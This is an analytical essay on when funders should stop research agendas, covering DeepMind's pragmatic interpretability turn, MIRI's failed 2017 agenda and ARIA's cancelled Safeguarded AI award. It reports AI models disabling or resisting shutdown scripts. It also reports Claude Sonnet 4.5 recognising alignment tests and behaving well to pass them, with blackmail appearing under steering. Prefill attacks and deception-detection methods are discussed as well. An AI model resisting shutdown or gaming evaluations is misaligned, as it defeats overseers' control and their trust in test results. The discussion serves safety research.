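Researchers should try the simplest methods first, such as rewording the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and design new ones only when these fail. The team did this when it investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The model's reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether to finish its maths problems or allow the shutdown. When the researchers wrote in the prompt that shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied, so they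 did not go on to study its internal workings. Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with this instruction, so the explanation may not extend to other models.

Some projects begin with curiosity and have no proxy task at the start. The team has stricter rules for these:

- Fix the length of the exploration in advance, and pause at least every few days to ask what the main idea is.
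- Aim for a good signal within two weeks on whether the direction is working, and drop it if there are no signs of life.
- At the end, look for a proxy task that confirms the findings, even one chosen after seeing them. If a real effort turns up nothing, move on.
- Anyone who still wants to continue without a proxy task should set a fixed extension, and do so only once.

The team set the two-week target for its own work. It accepts that the right length depends on the cost of the experiments and the number of people, and that research on new model architectures needs longer. In answer to objections, the team describes the limit more mildly, as a check after two weeks. Researchers can then continue if they still have ideas or see progress, or they can drop that approach and spend the next two weeks on another one to the same problem.

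The limit therefore applies to a single attempt, while a funder has to judge many attempts together. Suppose a funder gives an agenda a 50 percent chance of being sound. Suppose also that a sound agenda produces a promising result in one two-week attempt out of five, and an unsound one does so by luck in one out of twenty. After one failed attempt, the funder's estimate falls only to 46 percent. After ten, or about five months of work, it falls to 15 percent. The estimate would fall less if the attempts shared a flaw, as the autoencoder studies did.

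### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The team's main example is the usual set of alignment tests that Anthropic ran before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, which check whether a model will misbehave. According to Google DeepMind, the measured rate of misalignment unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, and it chose the most ethical action to pass them.

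A team led by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic used steering to reduce a model's awareness that it was being tested. The best steering vector was the difference in activations between just two prompts, only one of which looked like a test. When the team subtracted this vector during the alignment tests, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. Sparse autoencoders did no better, although a DeepMind team says it would once have predicted that they would help with such an abstract concept.

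The 8% shows that the 0% was misleading, but it isn't a reliable estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use. Steering only partly suppressed the awareness, and the DeepMind team considers today's alignment tests highly contrived. The vector might also have contained something related to misbehaviour, so subtracting it could have caused some of the bad behaviour. The team doesn't think this happened, but says researchers should check for it.

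The misalignment rate was itself a proxy for behaviour outside the laboratory, and it stopped measuring that behaviour just as it reached a perfect score. A research manager who judged an alignment agenda by it would have thought the agenda was a great success.

The DeepMind team uses this case to illustrate a project that starts with a goal and a proxy task. But according to the same document, the work began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use, and the model turned out to blackmail more. Nobody had set out to increase blackmail, and making that the goal would have ruined the experiment, because researchers rewarded for a higher rate could have searched for vectors that make a model behave badly. The obvious intermediate score, how rarely the model mentioned tests, was unreliable too, because several vectors stopped it from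 mentioning them at all but did not lead to blackmail. The example supports using a task to check a finding, but it is weaker evidence that a task should guide the research from the start.

Some evidence supports setting goals early. The DeepMind team found that reading through records of Gemini 3 Pro's training was much less productive until it chose a tentative goal. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the change of approach, Nanda still recommends following one's curiosity in a promising setting and then looking for a task.

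### How a proxy task can mislead

According to Goodhart's law, a measure becomes less reliable once people try to optimise it. The DeepMind team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now" in a model's written reasoning. The detector would do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but fail on a model that deceives strategically. Suppose a benchmark contains 100 lies, 95 of which come with an admission, and the detector catches 80. Over two years, its developers teach it to recognise more wordings, and its score rises from 80% to 95%. The agenda has still stalled, because the detector remains useless against a model that never writes its intentions down.

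The team tells researchers to attack their own proxy tasks and replace any that no longer track the goal. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a 2026 review that broadly supports the approach, objects that the team doesn't explain how to tell when a proxy has stopped tracking the goal. A funder can partly solve this by paying a second group to build a test that the first group never sees, in this case a set of lies without admissions. If the score rises on the public test but not on the hidden one, the proxy has failed. But the second group can only include kinds of deception that somebody has thought of.

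Proxy tasks can also favour methods that produce results early. In a prefill attack, a researcher writes the first words of a model's answer, such as "My secret plan is", and lets the model continue. The DeepMind team reports that this simple trick became the best available way to extract secret knowledge from models. A commenter on its post replied that the trick may work only because current models don't guard against it. More capable models might resist, and a method that reads activations could then do better, even though it does worse today. The commenter suggested giving a current model knowledge of the attack and comparing the methods again. One of the post's authors agreed that an artificial model can help test a specific point like this, but doubted that discoveries from exploring such a model freely would apply elsewhere. A funder can also check whether the simple method's lead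 has shrunk over several generations of models. If it has, the other method may deserve more time.

Sometimes a task tests the wrong prediction. Marks thought the harmful-intent experiment did this, since even a perfect autoencoder might not have produced a better classifier. The search for a model's hidden objective had a related problem, because text search did well partly by finding some obviously suspicious training documents in the investigators' data. The DeepMind team still admires the exercise, but thinks it is highly unclear whether such solutions would work on a real hidden goal.

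### Does a score of zero mean a stall?

Four days after the DeepMind team announced its change of direction, an OpenAI researcher defended the goal the team had given up. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) argues that a full understanding of neural networks would help distinguish an honest model from one that only behaves honestly for now, and would be more likely to apply to later systems. People who don't know why a safety method works can't predict when it will fail.

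Gao also thinks that researchers pursuing full understanding can measure their progress well. They can replace part of a model with what their explanation says that part does, then measure how much worse the model performs. If the explanation is right and complete, performance should not change. Another test is for circuits, small sets of connected parts that supposedly produce a behaviour. Researchers scramble everything outside the circuit and check whether the behaviour remains. Gao says that every existing method scores exactly zero on the strongest versions of these tests, so researchers have to use weaker ones.

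If every method scores zero on a test, a funder can't tell from that score whether the agenda has stalled, because the test may be too hard to show that some methods are better than others. To find out, the funder has to look at weaker tests and check whether researchers are passing stricter ones than before.

Gao's evidence suggests that researchers can now explain similar behaviours with much smaller circuits. In 2022, researchers explained how a small language model works out which of two people in a sentence received something. Their circuit had over two dozen attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, so the circuit contained more than 1,500 channels, and it left out another major type of component. By late 2025, Gao and colleagues could explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. Their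 test was also slightly stricter, because they replaced everything outside the circuit with averages from the model's general training text instead of averages from the task alone.

The two results are hard to compare, as Gao admits, because the newer circuits come from models the researchers trained from scratch to be easier to interpret. Gao guesses that the technique will extend to ordinary models. Until someone shows this, part of the improvement may come from studying easier models. Gao's next target is an interpretable model on the level of GPT-1 (released by OpenAI in 2018), but Gao sets no deadline. A funder could ask for a deadline and for a list of increasingly strict tests, in the order the group expects to pass them. If the group keeps publishing new circuits that pass only the old tests, the zero looks more like a stall. Gao says researchers have little incentive to write papers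 that apply a stricter test but seem no more impressive than earlier ones, so a funder could pay for that work directly.

Even steady progress on these tests would not be enough for the DeepMind team, which also wants ambitious interpretability to succeed on practical tasks. One commenter on Gao's post doubted the goal itself, because an AI system contains far more detail than any person could hold in mind. The commenter saw little reason to call the work ambitious rather than pragmatic if "full understanding" only means better but still partial explanations.

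Another commenter thought that practical tools can ultimately achieve less. If developers use a tool's readings to correct a model, they also reward the model for hiding whatever the tool detects, and a deeper understanding might be more robust to this. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* similarly argues that full understanding might one day guarantee that an AI system reports its beliefs honestly, and that pragmatic work has no obvious equivalent. In a stopping calculation, the ambitious agenda has a more valuable milestone but a smaller chance of reaching it each year.

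The two sides also work to different time horizons. The DeepMind team wants results within about ten years and particularly values work that pays off within two to five. The commenter who worried about hidden thoughts would call an agenda promising if it could produce results after ten years of work, perhaps with AI doing much of it. A funder who accepted every factual claim on both sides would still have to choose which horizon to plan for.

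### Discoveries that nobody planned

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, objected more generally to the DeepMind team's reasoning. He argued in the comments that choosing work for its expected impact, or because it should prove useful within ten years, steers people away from important scientific discoveries. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before developing them.

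Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that the vast majority of the world's progress comes from incremental approaches. Nanda said he didn't expect anything to "solve" alignment but thought incremental work could greatly reduce the risk. A radically new approach might reduce it even more or waste a lot of time, and he didn't know which.

The post concedes more to Ngo than these replies do. It says that undirected science may well produce the most important insights, that members of the team disagree about how much of it to do, and that part of the field should do it. The team's argument is about what one more researcher should do. The team thinks curiosity-driven work already attracts more people than its value justifies, because researchers enjoy it. That argument depends on how many people do each kind of work, which the team says it finds hard to judge. *Shallow Review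 of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers work on pragmatic interpretability, but that range is too wide to settle the question.

Newton and Darwin are also examples that Ngo chose because they succeeded. Neural networks are a similarly selective example. Chris Potts of Stanford recalls in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that people once mocked them as a dead end. A funder sees the whole field, including people who follow their curiosity for decades and find nothing. The DeepMind team makes this point when it says that the hard part is identifying the great ideas, rather than persevering with them.

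Ngo gave a more useful reason to prefer science when he clarified his position. He argued that if a scientific approach succeeds, people will know in advance that it works, whereas with an engineering approach they may have to get lucky. This difference matters a great deal if the first real test of a safety method is on a dangerous system. He also said that he had aimed his harshest remarks at other parts of the field, and that mechanistic interpretability was one of only two areas that seemed robustly good to him.

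*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) answers the DeepMind team with the story of Galileo. In 1609 Galileo improved the new Dutch spyglass and showed the Venetian Senate that it could reveal ships hours before they were visible to the naked eye. He then pointed it at the sky, where it had no practical use, and saw craters on the Moon and the moons of Jupiter. A reader objected that Galileo had been thinking about the great astronomical questions of his time for years and hoped the telescope would help with them. Bau agreed and revised the text.

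With that correction, the story fits the DeepMind team's advice fairly well. Galileo had a serious question, an instrument already proven on a practical task, and an unexplored setting. He was sketching the Moon within months of hearing about the spyglass. The case for curiosity without any time limit needs examples in which early signs took much longer to appear. Bau also wants to know what thinking and meaning are, even if the answers have no practical use. A safety funder can agree that this is worth knowing and still leave it to general science funding.

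### Can one score measure both usefulness and understanding?

Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher who has long argued for grounding interpretability in practical problems, criticises both camps in *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025). He says that pragmatic researchers pay too little attention to how networks build complex calculations out of simpler ones, and that the ambitious programme seems very indirect and possibly unachievable. He proposes training AI assistants to interpret models, using tasks they can do well only if they have learned something about a model's internal structure.

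Predictive Concept Decoders, from Steinhardt's group, are an example of research that can be tested quickly. An encoder compresses a model's activations into a short list of concepts. A decoder then uses only this list to predict the model's behaviour or answer a person's questions about it. Researchers can quickly score the predictions against what the model does, and can try to raise the score by adding data and computing power. The score should rise only if the list captures something real about the model. But most of the understanding might then be in the encoder and decoder, while a person sees only a list of words. Steinhardt therefore suggests rewarding such AI assistants for making claims that people can test.

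In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026), Yogesh argues that judging research by a single score, such as a model's rate of deception, will usually displace work that teaches us something true about the model. Studying a model's internals costs more than changing its prompts, but a manager who judges by the score compares the two directly. The projects that survive are those that beat the simple baseline, whether or not they taught anyone anything. Yogesh's example is a recent method in which one language model describes another's activations in words. Its developers warn that the description can include things the activations don't contain, so the method might fail both as an explanation and as a safety monitor.

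The DeepMind team's written rules partly address this criticism. If a project aims at understanding, its proxy task can be a surprising prediction that comes true, and beating other methods matters less. But the team also says that most safety-relevant contributions from today's models concern methods, and it considers comparison with baselines crucial for those. So the criticism still applies to much of the work the team wants. A research manager could limit the damage by recording confirmed predictions separately from task scores and deciding beforehand which will count at the project's review.

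### Was the disappointment foreseeable?

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, thanked Nanda for announcing the change openly, since most people "pivot quietly". He also wrote that the outcome had been entirely foreseeable and that he had been sceptical of mechanistic interpretability for years, which he said was why he had left interpretability out of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, a 2021 list of research problems. He linked to a later list of open problems that criticised such work, and to a more recent article that called the search for mechanistic interpretability misguided.

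This supports his claim to have doubted the agenda early, but an omission from a list is a weak prediction because it doesn't specify which method would fail, at what task or by when. Hendrycks's comment adds no such forecast. To learn from his record, a funder would also need to know which other agendas he doubted and how they turned out.

Others had similar doubts before the change. The DeepMind team thanks Shah for reaching many of its conclusions well before it did. Nanda himself had argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that the field's tools are too error-prone to justify very confident conclusions, and that interpretability should be one safeguard among several. These warnings were available, but funders had no agreed test for deciding when to act.

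Hendrycks blamed the approach's long dominance partly on "genius worship" of Chris Olah, one of the founders of the field. If he is right, the number of talented people working on the approach was weaker evidence for it than it seemed, because many of them had relied on one person's judgement. They may also have chosen it because it was the most developed plan for looking inside models. A funder could try to separate these explanations by asking researchers which result convinced them and whether they had checked it themselves.

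### The discovery of July 2026

A later result from Anthropic allows a rough test of both positions. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 for concepts that the model was ready to put into words, whether or not it did so. At each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activations would alter the model's later output, then averaged the results over many texts to remove effects specific to any one text. They call this method the Jacobian lens and the patterns it finds the J-space. These patterns account for less than a tenth of the variation in any layer.

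Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe some of the experiments. When the model had to work out 3² − 2 silently while writing an unrelated sentence, the J-space contained 9 and then 7. In another experiment, the model read a Spanish passage and the researchers replaced "Spanish" in the J-space with "French". The model then said the passage was in French and gave the franc as the country's old currency, but it still continued the passage in Spanish. Anthropic reports that a model without the use of its J-space still conversed normally but lost its higher-order abilities.

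The work seems to have been exploratory, though it was guided by the theory that information becomes conscious when it is available to many processes in the brain at once. Dehaene and Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop this theory, write that, according to Lindsey, the researchers looked for concepts the model could report. The researchers then found that the rest of the network used the same concepts for flexible reasoning. Nobody had chosen this as a proxy task. The researchers used safety tasks, such as looking for hidden deception, to see what the discovery could be used for.

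Nanda, whom Anthropic also invited to comment, thought the most interesting claim by far was the scientific one, that models have such a working memory, and he found it convincing. He was only "somewhat persuaded" that the lens was useful in practice. In one case it showed words such as "fake" and "injection" when the model received invented search results, and Nanda admitted he would not have thought of that explanation on a first reading. But he expected many false alarms. An automated auditor did moderately better with the lens than with sparse autoencoders in some settings and much worse in others, such as detecting attempts to cheat on a task.

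A manager who saw only the auditing scores might have judged the lens moderately useful, like the other tools, and missed the part that impressed Nanda most. This supports Yogesh's worry about task scores. It offers less support for the goal of full understanding, because the lens finds some of what a model has stored but reveals little about how the model calculated it. The other short tests worked well. The researchers predicted what would happen when they swapped one concept for another, and they could check the result immediately. Nanda's group reproduced the main findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, using only 25 short texts to build the lens, and soon found another effect.

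A project by one of Lindsey's trainees suggests that a strict time limit could end useful research too early. The researchers began with the vague question of what a model's "assistant" character is, and spent a month or two trying things without a clear goal. They found a pattern in the activations that seemed to correspond to the character, and only then used it for measurable tasks, such as making models harder to jailbreak. A two-week limit with a single two-week extension could have ended the project before it found anything. This one success doesn't show how long exploratory work should continue, because nobody has counted the similar searches that found nothing. The DeepMind team accepts looser limits for Lindsey's group, which has unusually good judgement and early access to new models that few others have studied, but it doesn't expect most researchers to have the same advantages.

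## Why did MIRI give up the research agenda it began in 2017?

Outsiders can check the judgement of Lindsey's group against what it publishes. They had little chance to do so with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which in 2018 asked its supporters to trust its judgement while it published almost nothing about its main research. In 2020 MIRI's leaders announced that this research had largely failed.

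Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded MIRI in 2000 under a different name. They wanted to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, but Yudkowsky soon became convinced that such a system could be very dangerous. From 2013, MIRI concentrated on Agent Foundations, the mathematical study of idealised reasoners. The usual mathematics treats an agent as separate from its surroundings, like a chess player looking at a board. But an AI system acting in the world is part of that world, is much smaller than it, and has to reason about itself. MIRI's best-known result, logical induction, describes how a reasoner could assign sensible probabilities to mathematical claims it hasn't yet proved.

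MIRI wanted to clear up basic confusions about what alignment means, so that later developers could understand the problem properly. It called this "deconfusion", and didn't expect anyone to build AI systems directly from the results. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, compared it to the progress made in understanding infinity, which puzzled even the best mathematicians of 1700 but which a student today can learn to reason about.

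### A confidential agenda

In 2017 MIRI began a second agenda alongside its mathematical work. Soares (2018) disclosed its general aims in *2018 Update*. The most ambitious was to replace gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks through many small corrections, with a new foundation designed from the start to be transparent and easy to align. The researchers also wanted to find parts of thinking that they could make transparent, and to run experiments on deeper alignment problems than anyone had yet tested on a computer. They wrote software to test their intuitions, but Soares warned that their algorithms would not be classifying images any time soon.

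MIRI (2017) announced in December that it hoped to hire about ten research staff over two years, most of them software engineers. It expected its budget to grow from $1.9 million in 2017 to $3.5 million in 2019, and reminded donors that most experiments don't work. Hiring went nearly to plan. MIRI (2019) reported eight additional research staff, with a ninth due to start in February 2020. Spending grew much faster than planned, to at least $5.4 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020, by MIRI's later figures. These totals also include the mathematical work and, in 2020, the cost of moving staff during the pandemic. MIRI called the new agenda its largest focus but didn't report its cost separately.

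From 2018, MIRI's policy was to keep results internal unless someone made a case for releasing them. Soares worried that a better theory of optimisation might help other people build more powerful AI. He gave two examples to show why MIRI couldn't know in advance which of its discoveries would do this. Interval arithmetic keeps an upper and a lower bound on each number in a calculation, which controls rounding errors but doesn't make computers faster, so publishing it is harmless. Probability theory can't recognise pictures by itself, but it helped researchers invent machine learning systems that can. Soares also said researchers thought more freely when they knew their ideas would stay private.

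Soares accepted that donors would find it harder to tell whether the work deserved support. He wrote that MIRI had long-term models of which short-term feats would indicate progress, but he didn't say what those feats were. MIRI had already been making yearly public forecasts of progress on its open mathematical problems, a job that the mathematician Scott Garrabrant took over from Soares in *2018 research plans and predictions*.

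### "Largely failed"

MIRI's reports on the new agenda became less positive over time. *2018 in Review* (2019) described progress as "steady and significant, in line with our high expectations", though slower than MIRI's leaders would have liked. In December 2019 they still saw steady progress but were disappointed with the concrete results. A year later, Soares wrote in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed".

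Soares said that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left in the research to keep putting their main efforts into it. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. He and many others at MIRI still had some hope for the theory, but trying to rescue the project would have left them less time to look for a better one.

It is hard to say how far the results fell short, because MIRI's publicly stated hopes had no dates or measurable milestones. In 2018 Soares wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon". Some of his colleagues hoped the research would eventually open a way to attack every basic alignment problem. He thought it very possible that MIRI could resolve enough confusion to pass on its understanding before anyone built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most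 intellectual work.

That last hope had an implicit deadline. Soares said MIRI stopped partly because the work was moving too slowly given how soon he thought AGI might arrive. Two leaders could agree about the quality of the research and that the new foundations needed another fifteen years. The one who expected AGI in ten years would stop, while the one who expected it in thirty would probably continue. MIRI's loss of hope therefore reflected both a judgment about the research and a forecast about AI that a funder may not share.

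MIRI's working conditions may have affected the timing too. When the pandemic closed the Berkeley office, many researchers moved to the countryside to live and work together. MIRI said this had led to quicker feedback, more experiments on the most important questions, and more changes of direction, the biggest of which was dropping the 2017 agenda.

### What an insider's doubt is worth

Soares and Yudkowsky had helped devise the research and knew it better than anyone outside MIRI. They had reasons to want it to succeed and to describe it favourably to donors, so their admission that it failed is more credible than their earlier reports of progress.

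An admission of failure can change a funder's estimate of an agenda much more than a report of progress does, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose a funder thinks an agenda has a 50 percent chance of being sound. The leaders of a sound agenda report good progress in 95 percent of years, and the leaders of an unsound one do so in 80 percent, because they are optimistic or need the money. A good report then raises the funder's estimate only to 54 percent, while an admission of failure lowers it to 20 percent. A funder who relies on the leaders' reports will learn very little until the leaders give up.

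Even then the funder doesn't learn the cause, and Soares's three possible explanations lead to different decisions. If MIRI carried out the work badly, another team could try the same idea. If the subject was too hard, a larger or more patient effort might succeed. If the theory was wrong, nobody should repeat it. Because MIRI had not published the work, other researchers couldn't investigate which explanation was right or apply Lakatos's test, which requires a record of what the researchers predicted. Confidentiality therefore made the agenda hard to assess while it was running and limited what others could learn from its failure.

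### Growing support from a sceptical funder

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, made four general support grants to MIRI between 2016 and 2020, worth $14.6 million in total.

| Awarded | Amount | Period | Main basis for the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | Technical review, plus MIRI's wider contributions |
| October 2017 | $3.75M | 3 years | A very positive review of one result |
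| February 2019 | $2.65M, including a later addition | 2 years | Average of a committee's votes |
| February 2020 | $7.70M | 2 years | Average of a committee's votes |

Open Philanthropy's 2016 review was unusually thorough. MIRI submitted five recent results, all from Agent Foundations. Four technical advisers and eight academics took part, and an Open Philanthropy employee spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made fairly limited progress and that the agenda had little potential to reduce risk compared with other research it might fund. It judged the combined output to be roughly what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years.

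MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they wouldn't have time for enough discussion. If so, their reaction was weak evidence. Open Philanthropy accepted some of this argument by calling its view of the agenda's potential particularly tentative. It decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year but still gave $500,000, partly because few people were qualified to judge the work, and partly because MIRI had drawn attention to alignment early and might bring more researchers into the field. It planned a deeper reassessment in two years. To renew the grant then, it would probably need a stronger case for Agent Foundations, impressive results from a newer machine learning agenda, or other new benefits.

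Instead, Open Philanthropy increased its support after about a year. Its page on the 2017 grant, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, explains that an outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction. Its technical advisers' arguments still left the foundation sceptical on balance, but it now thought MIRI's research had a real chance of being extremely valuable, and it aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. Logical induction came from MIRI's older agenda, and the review arrived just as MIRI was starting to move its main effort to the new one.

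For the next two grants, a committee of Open Philanthropy staff and trusted outside advisers voted on how to divide a budget among several organisations, and the foundation averaged the votes. Open Philanthropy said in 2019, and again in 2020, that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before. It didn't mention a new technical review in either explanation. In *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, it admitted that it wasn't providing the oversight and vetting it would have liked, and warned that other donors sometimes overestimated how deeply it had investigated these organisations.

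Open Philanthropy's support for MIRI grew as insiders lost confidence in the research. MIRI (2020) announced the last of the four grants as its largest to date. Together with money still due from the previous grant, it provided $4.38 million a year, about 60 percent of MIRI's expected budget and nearly nine times the first grant. Good Ventures, the foundation that supplied most of the money, dates the award to February 2020 on its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* page. That was two months after MIRI publicly expressed disappointment with its results and ten months before it announced that the research had failed.

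This doesn't show that a careful outside review would have missed the stall. The only thorough review reached a sceptical conclusion, although it concerned a different agenda. The foundation kept the first grant small because of its doubts, but these affected later grants less because general support funds an organisation rather than an agenda. The renewal conditions were also loose, since almost any new achievement could count as a benefit of some other kind. Averaging a committee's votes can reduce the effect of individual errors, but it can't add information that no member has.

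Confidential work can be reviewed to some extent. In 2016, before logical induction was public, MIRI presented the result in person to two of Open Philanthropy's reviewers. It could have given a funder a sealed list of the results it expected from the new agenda, and let one trusted outsider check each year which it had achieved. That would have revealed little to competitors and given the committee evidence besides MIRI's reputation on which to base its vote.

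General support made it easier for MIRI to be honest, because its leaders could end the agenda without losing the grant. A grant tied to the agenda would have given them a reason to prolong it, as Bergemann and Hege's model predicts. MIRI already had so much money that it held no formal fundraiser that winter, and it received more major donations in 2021.

### Where the people and money went

Some staff on the 2017 agenda left MIRI, some tried to rescue the work, and others moved to new experiments. In 2021 and 2022, according to MIRI (2024), the organisation looked for better plans, supported both of its research programmes on a small scale, and published many of its general views about AI risk. It also helped set up an office for other safety groups, including Redwood Research, a nonprofit to which it often referred engineers.

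Agent Foundations had continued throughout. In 2020 MIRI named two pieces of this public work as its most interesting. Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between an agent and its surroundings. Infra-Bayesianism, by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, describes how to reason when the truth may not be among the hypotheses being considered. In 2021 and 2022 the Agent Foundations team stayed the same size, and MIRI did not try to expand it.

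In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. It wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. MIRI made this change mainly because it now thought the whole field was very unlikely to solve alignment in time, rather than because its 2017 agenda had failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and in a poll of most of its researchers in late 2023, the median forecast was that AGI would arrive in nine years. Politicians and the public had also taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected.

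Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, disagreed in the announcement, arguing that research was the organisation's greater advantage in the medium to long term. She wanted more technical work that could support regulation, such as safety standards, and suggested drawing on MIRI's experience with Agent Foundations.

At the end of 2024 MIRI still supported some alignment research but was mainly building up its communications and technical governance teams. It had about $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years, and didn't know how many of the funders who had supported its alignment research in 2019 would pay for policy work. In 2025 MIRI ran its first formal fundraiser since 2019. That year Open Philanthropy marked some topics with a dagger, including foundational work on agents.

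### Did MIRI stop at the right time?

Some readers admired the 2024 change of strategy, and one commenter on the announcement (MIRI, 2024) called it "rational, timely, humble". The 2020 decision has a good claim to the same praise. MIRI gave up its largest project after less than four years, while it had plenty of money, and its leaders admitted that they might have been at fault. The last planned hire had been due to start only ten months earlier, so the full team arguably never had a proper chance.

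However, the main reason for stopping predated 2020. Soares had written two years earlier that haste was essential and that many of his colleagues found the speed of machine learning alarming. An agenda to replace gradient descent had to produce something usable before systems trained by gradient descent became dangerous, so faster progress in machine learning was a reason to set an early date for review. If MIRI had stopped in December 2019, when it first said publicly that its results were disappointing, it could have moved its researchers a year sooner. This would have saved much less than the $7.7 million it spent in 2020, since most of the staff would have stayed and the other programmes would have continued. But the delay was probably worse than the expense for people who believed they had little time.

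MIRI's judgement about the rest of the field needs evidence beyond the failure of its own agenda. In 2020 MIRI said that losing hope in its own approach had not made it more optimistic about other people's. By 2024 it said that most of the field worked on topics unrelated to the core difficulties, or assumed those difficulties away. A commenter on the 2024 announcement replied that perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever developed original approaches to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions. Shared assumptions can slow a field. Physicists in the late nineteenth century spent decades looking for the ether because they all took absolute rest for granted, and progress seemed slow until Einstein dropped that assumption. The commenter suspected that MIRI had mistaken the limits of its own framework for the limits of the problem, and wanted more people to try independent approaches.

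MIRI had reasons for its pessimism apart from its own failure, particularly its forecast of when AGI would arrive. But its view of which difficulties were central came from the same small group whose theory may have been flawed. A funder can give a lot of weight to Soares and Yudkowsky when they say their own project isn't working, because they had seen the evidence and had little to gain by saying so. Neither reason applies when they judge other people's research, so their opinion there should count as one expert view among several. Coefficient Giving evidently took a different view when it funded Resolution. Another commenter on MIRI's announcement suggested that if alignment turns out to be easier than MIRI says, people should also trust MIRI less on other subjects.

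## When does progress in AI make funding an agenda unnecessary?

MIRI gave up its 2017 agenda partly because AI was advancing faster than its research. Rapid progress in AI can also make funding an agenda unnecessary, because the results will probably come without it. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) gave this reason in November 2025 when it cancelled an £18m award, about 30 percent of its Safeguarded AI programme's budget.

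### AI with mathematical guarantees

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (April 2025), a call for proposals, sets out the original plan, which was to use powerful AI systems where a mistake could be disastrous, without having to trust the systems themselves.

For an electricity grid, for example, engineers working with AI assistants might write a mathematical model of the grid and a precise definition of safety, such as a limit on the probability of a blackout. A far more capable AI system, sealed off because nobody would trust it to run the grid directly, would then design a control program and a proof that the program stays within the limit. A separate checker would verify the proof before anyone used the program, and a more cautious backup would take over if a safety check failed later. ARIA calls this arrangement a gatekeeper. Its guarantee depends on the accuracy of the mathematical model, so a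 kind of storm that the engineers left out could still cause a blackout.

ARIA divided the work into three technical areas. The first would build tools for writing the models and safety requirements. The second, known as TA2, would adapt frontier AI models, the most capable available, to help write and reason about the models, find proofs and train the control programs. The third would test the whole system in real industries. University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports nine teams in that area's first phase.

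ARIA planned to give all the TA2 money to one non-profit, which would work through 2026 and 2027. Because criminals or hostile states could misuse the same abilities, ARIA wanted the non-profit to have unusually strong security and an independent board. ARIA expected most of the non-profit's inventions to remain trade secrets, according to its *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest*.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a second call published in June, asked for proposals of 30 to 50 pages by 1 October, along with conditional promises of at least £3.6m from other funders. Up to five teams would share £1m and spend three and a half months preparing full proposals, but anyone could apply for the main award. ARIA had already warned that it might choose nobody if it wasn't confident in any of the teams.

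Both calls required applicants to propose measures of progress, report how well off-the-shelf tools already did on them, and predict how the scores would change over two years, allowing for general improvements in AI. Other funders could copy this requirement. If an applicant expects its system to prove 80 percent of a set of safety claims by the end of 2027, and expects an ordinary commercial model to prove 75 percent by then, the grant would be paying for the five-point difference.

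### Cancelling before the award

David Dalrymple, the programme's director, explained the cancellation in ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every frontier model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected, and measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, had also exceeded expectations. He said he was responding to a trend across four or five models rather than to any single one. He now expected many of the capabilities that TA2 would have developed to "come online soon by default", so a dedicated team seemed much less valuable than when he had planned it.

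Even so, Dalrymple hadn't thought of cancelling so close to the application deadline. He mentioned to two colleagues that he would probably select no one, and ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive.

ARIA judged that the agenda had been overtaken, not that it had failed, which ARIA could hardly have judged before the main work began. Deciding this early was cheap, since ARIA had set aside only £1m for the planning stage. But Dalrymple had been ready to finish a selection process that he expected to end without a winner, because it was already under way. A scheduled review can also delay a decision to stop. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a listing of another call in the programme, projects worth £14.2m in total would face a decision to continue or stop after 12 months. Such a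 date guarantees that somebody will consider stopping, but a manager whose forecast changes in month four has no reason to wait for it.

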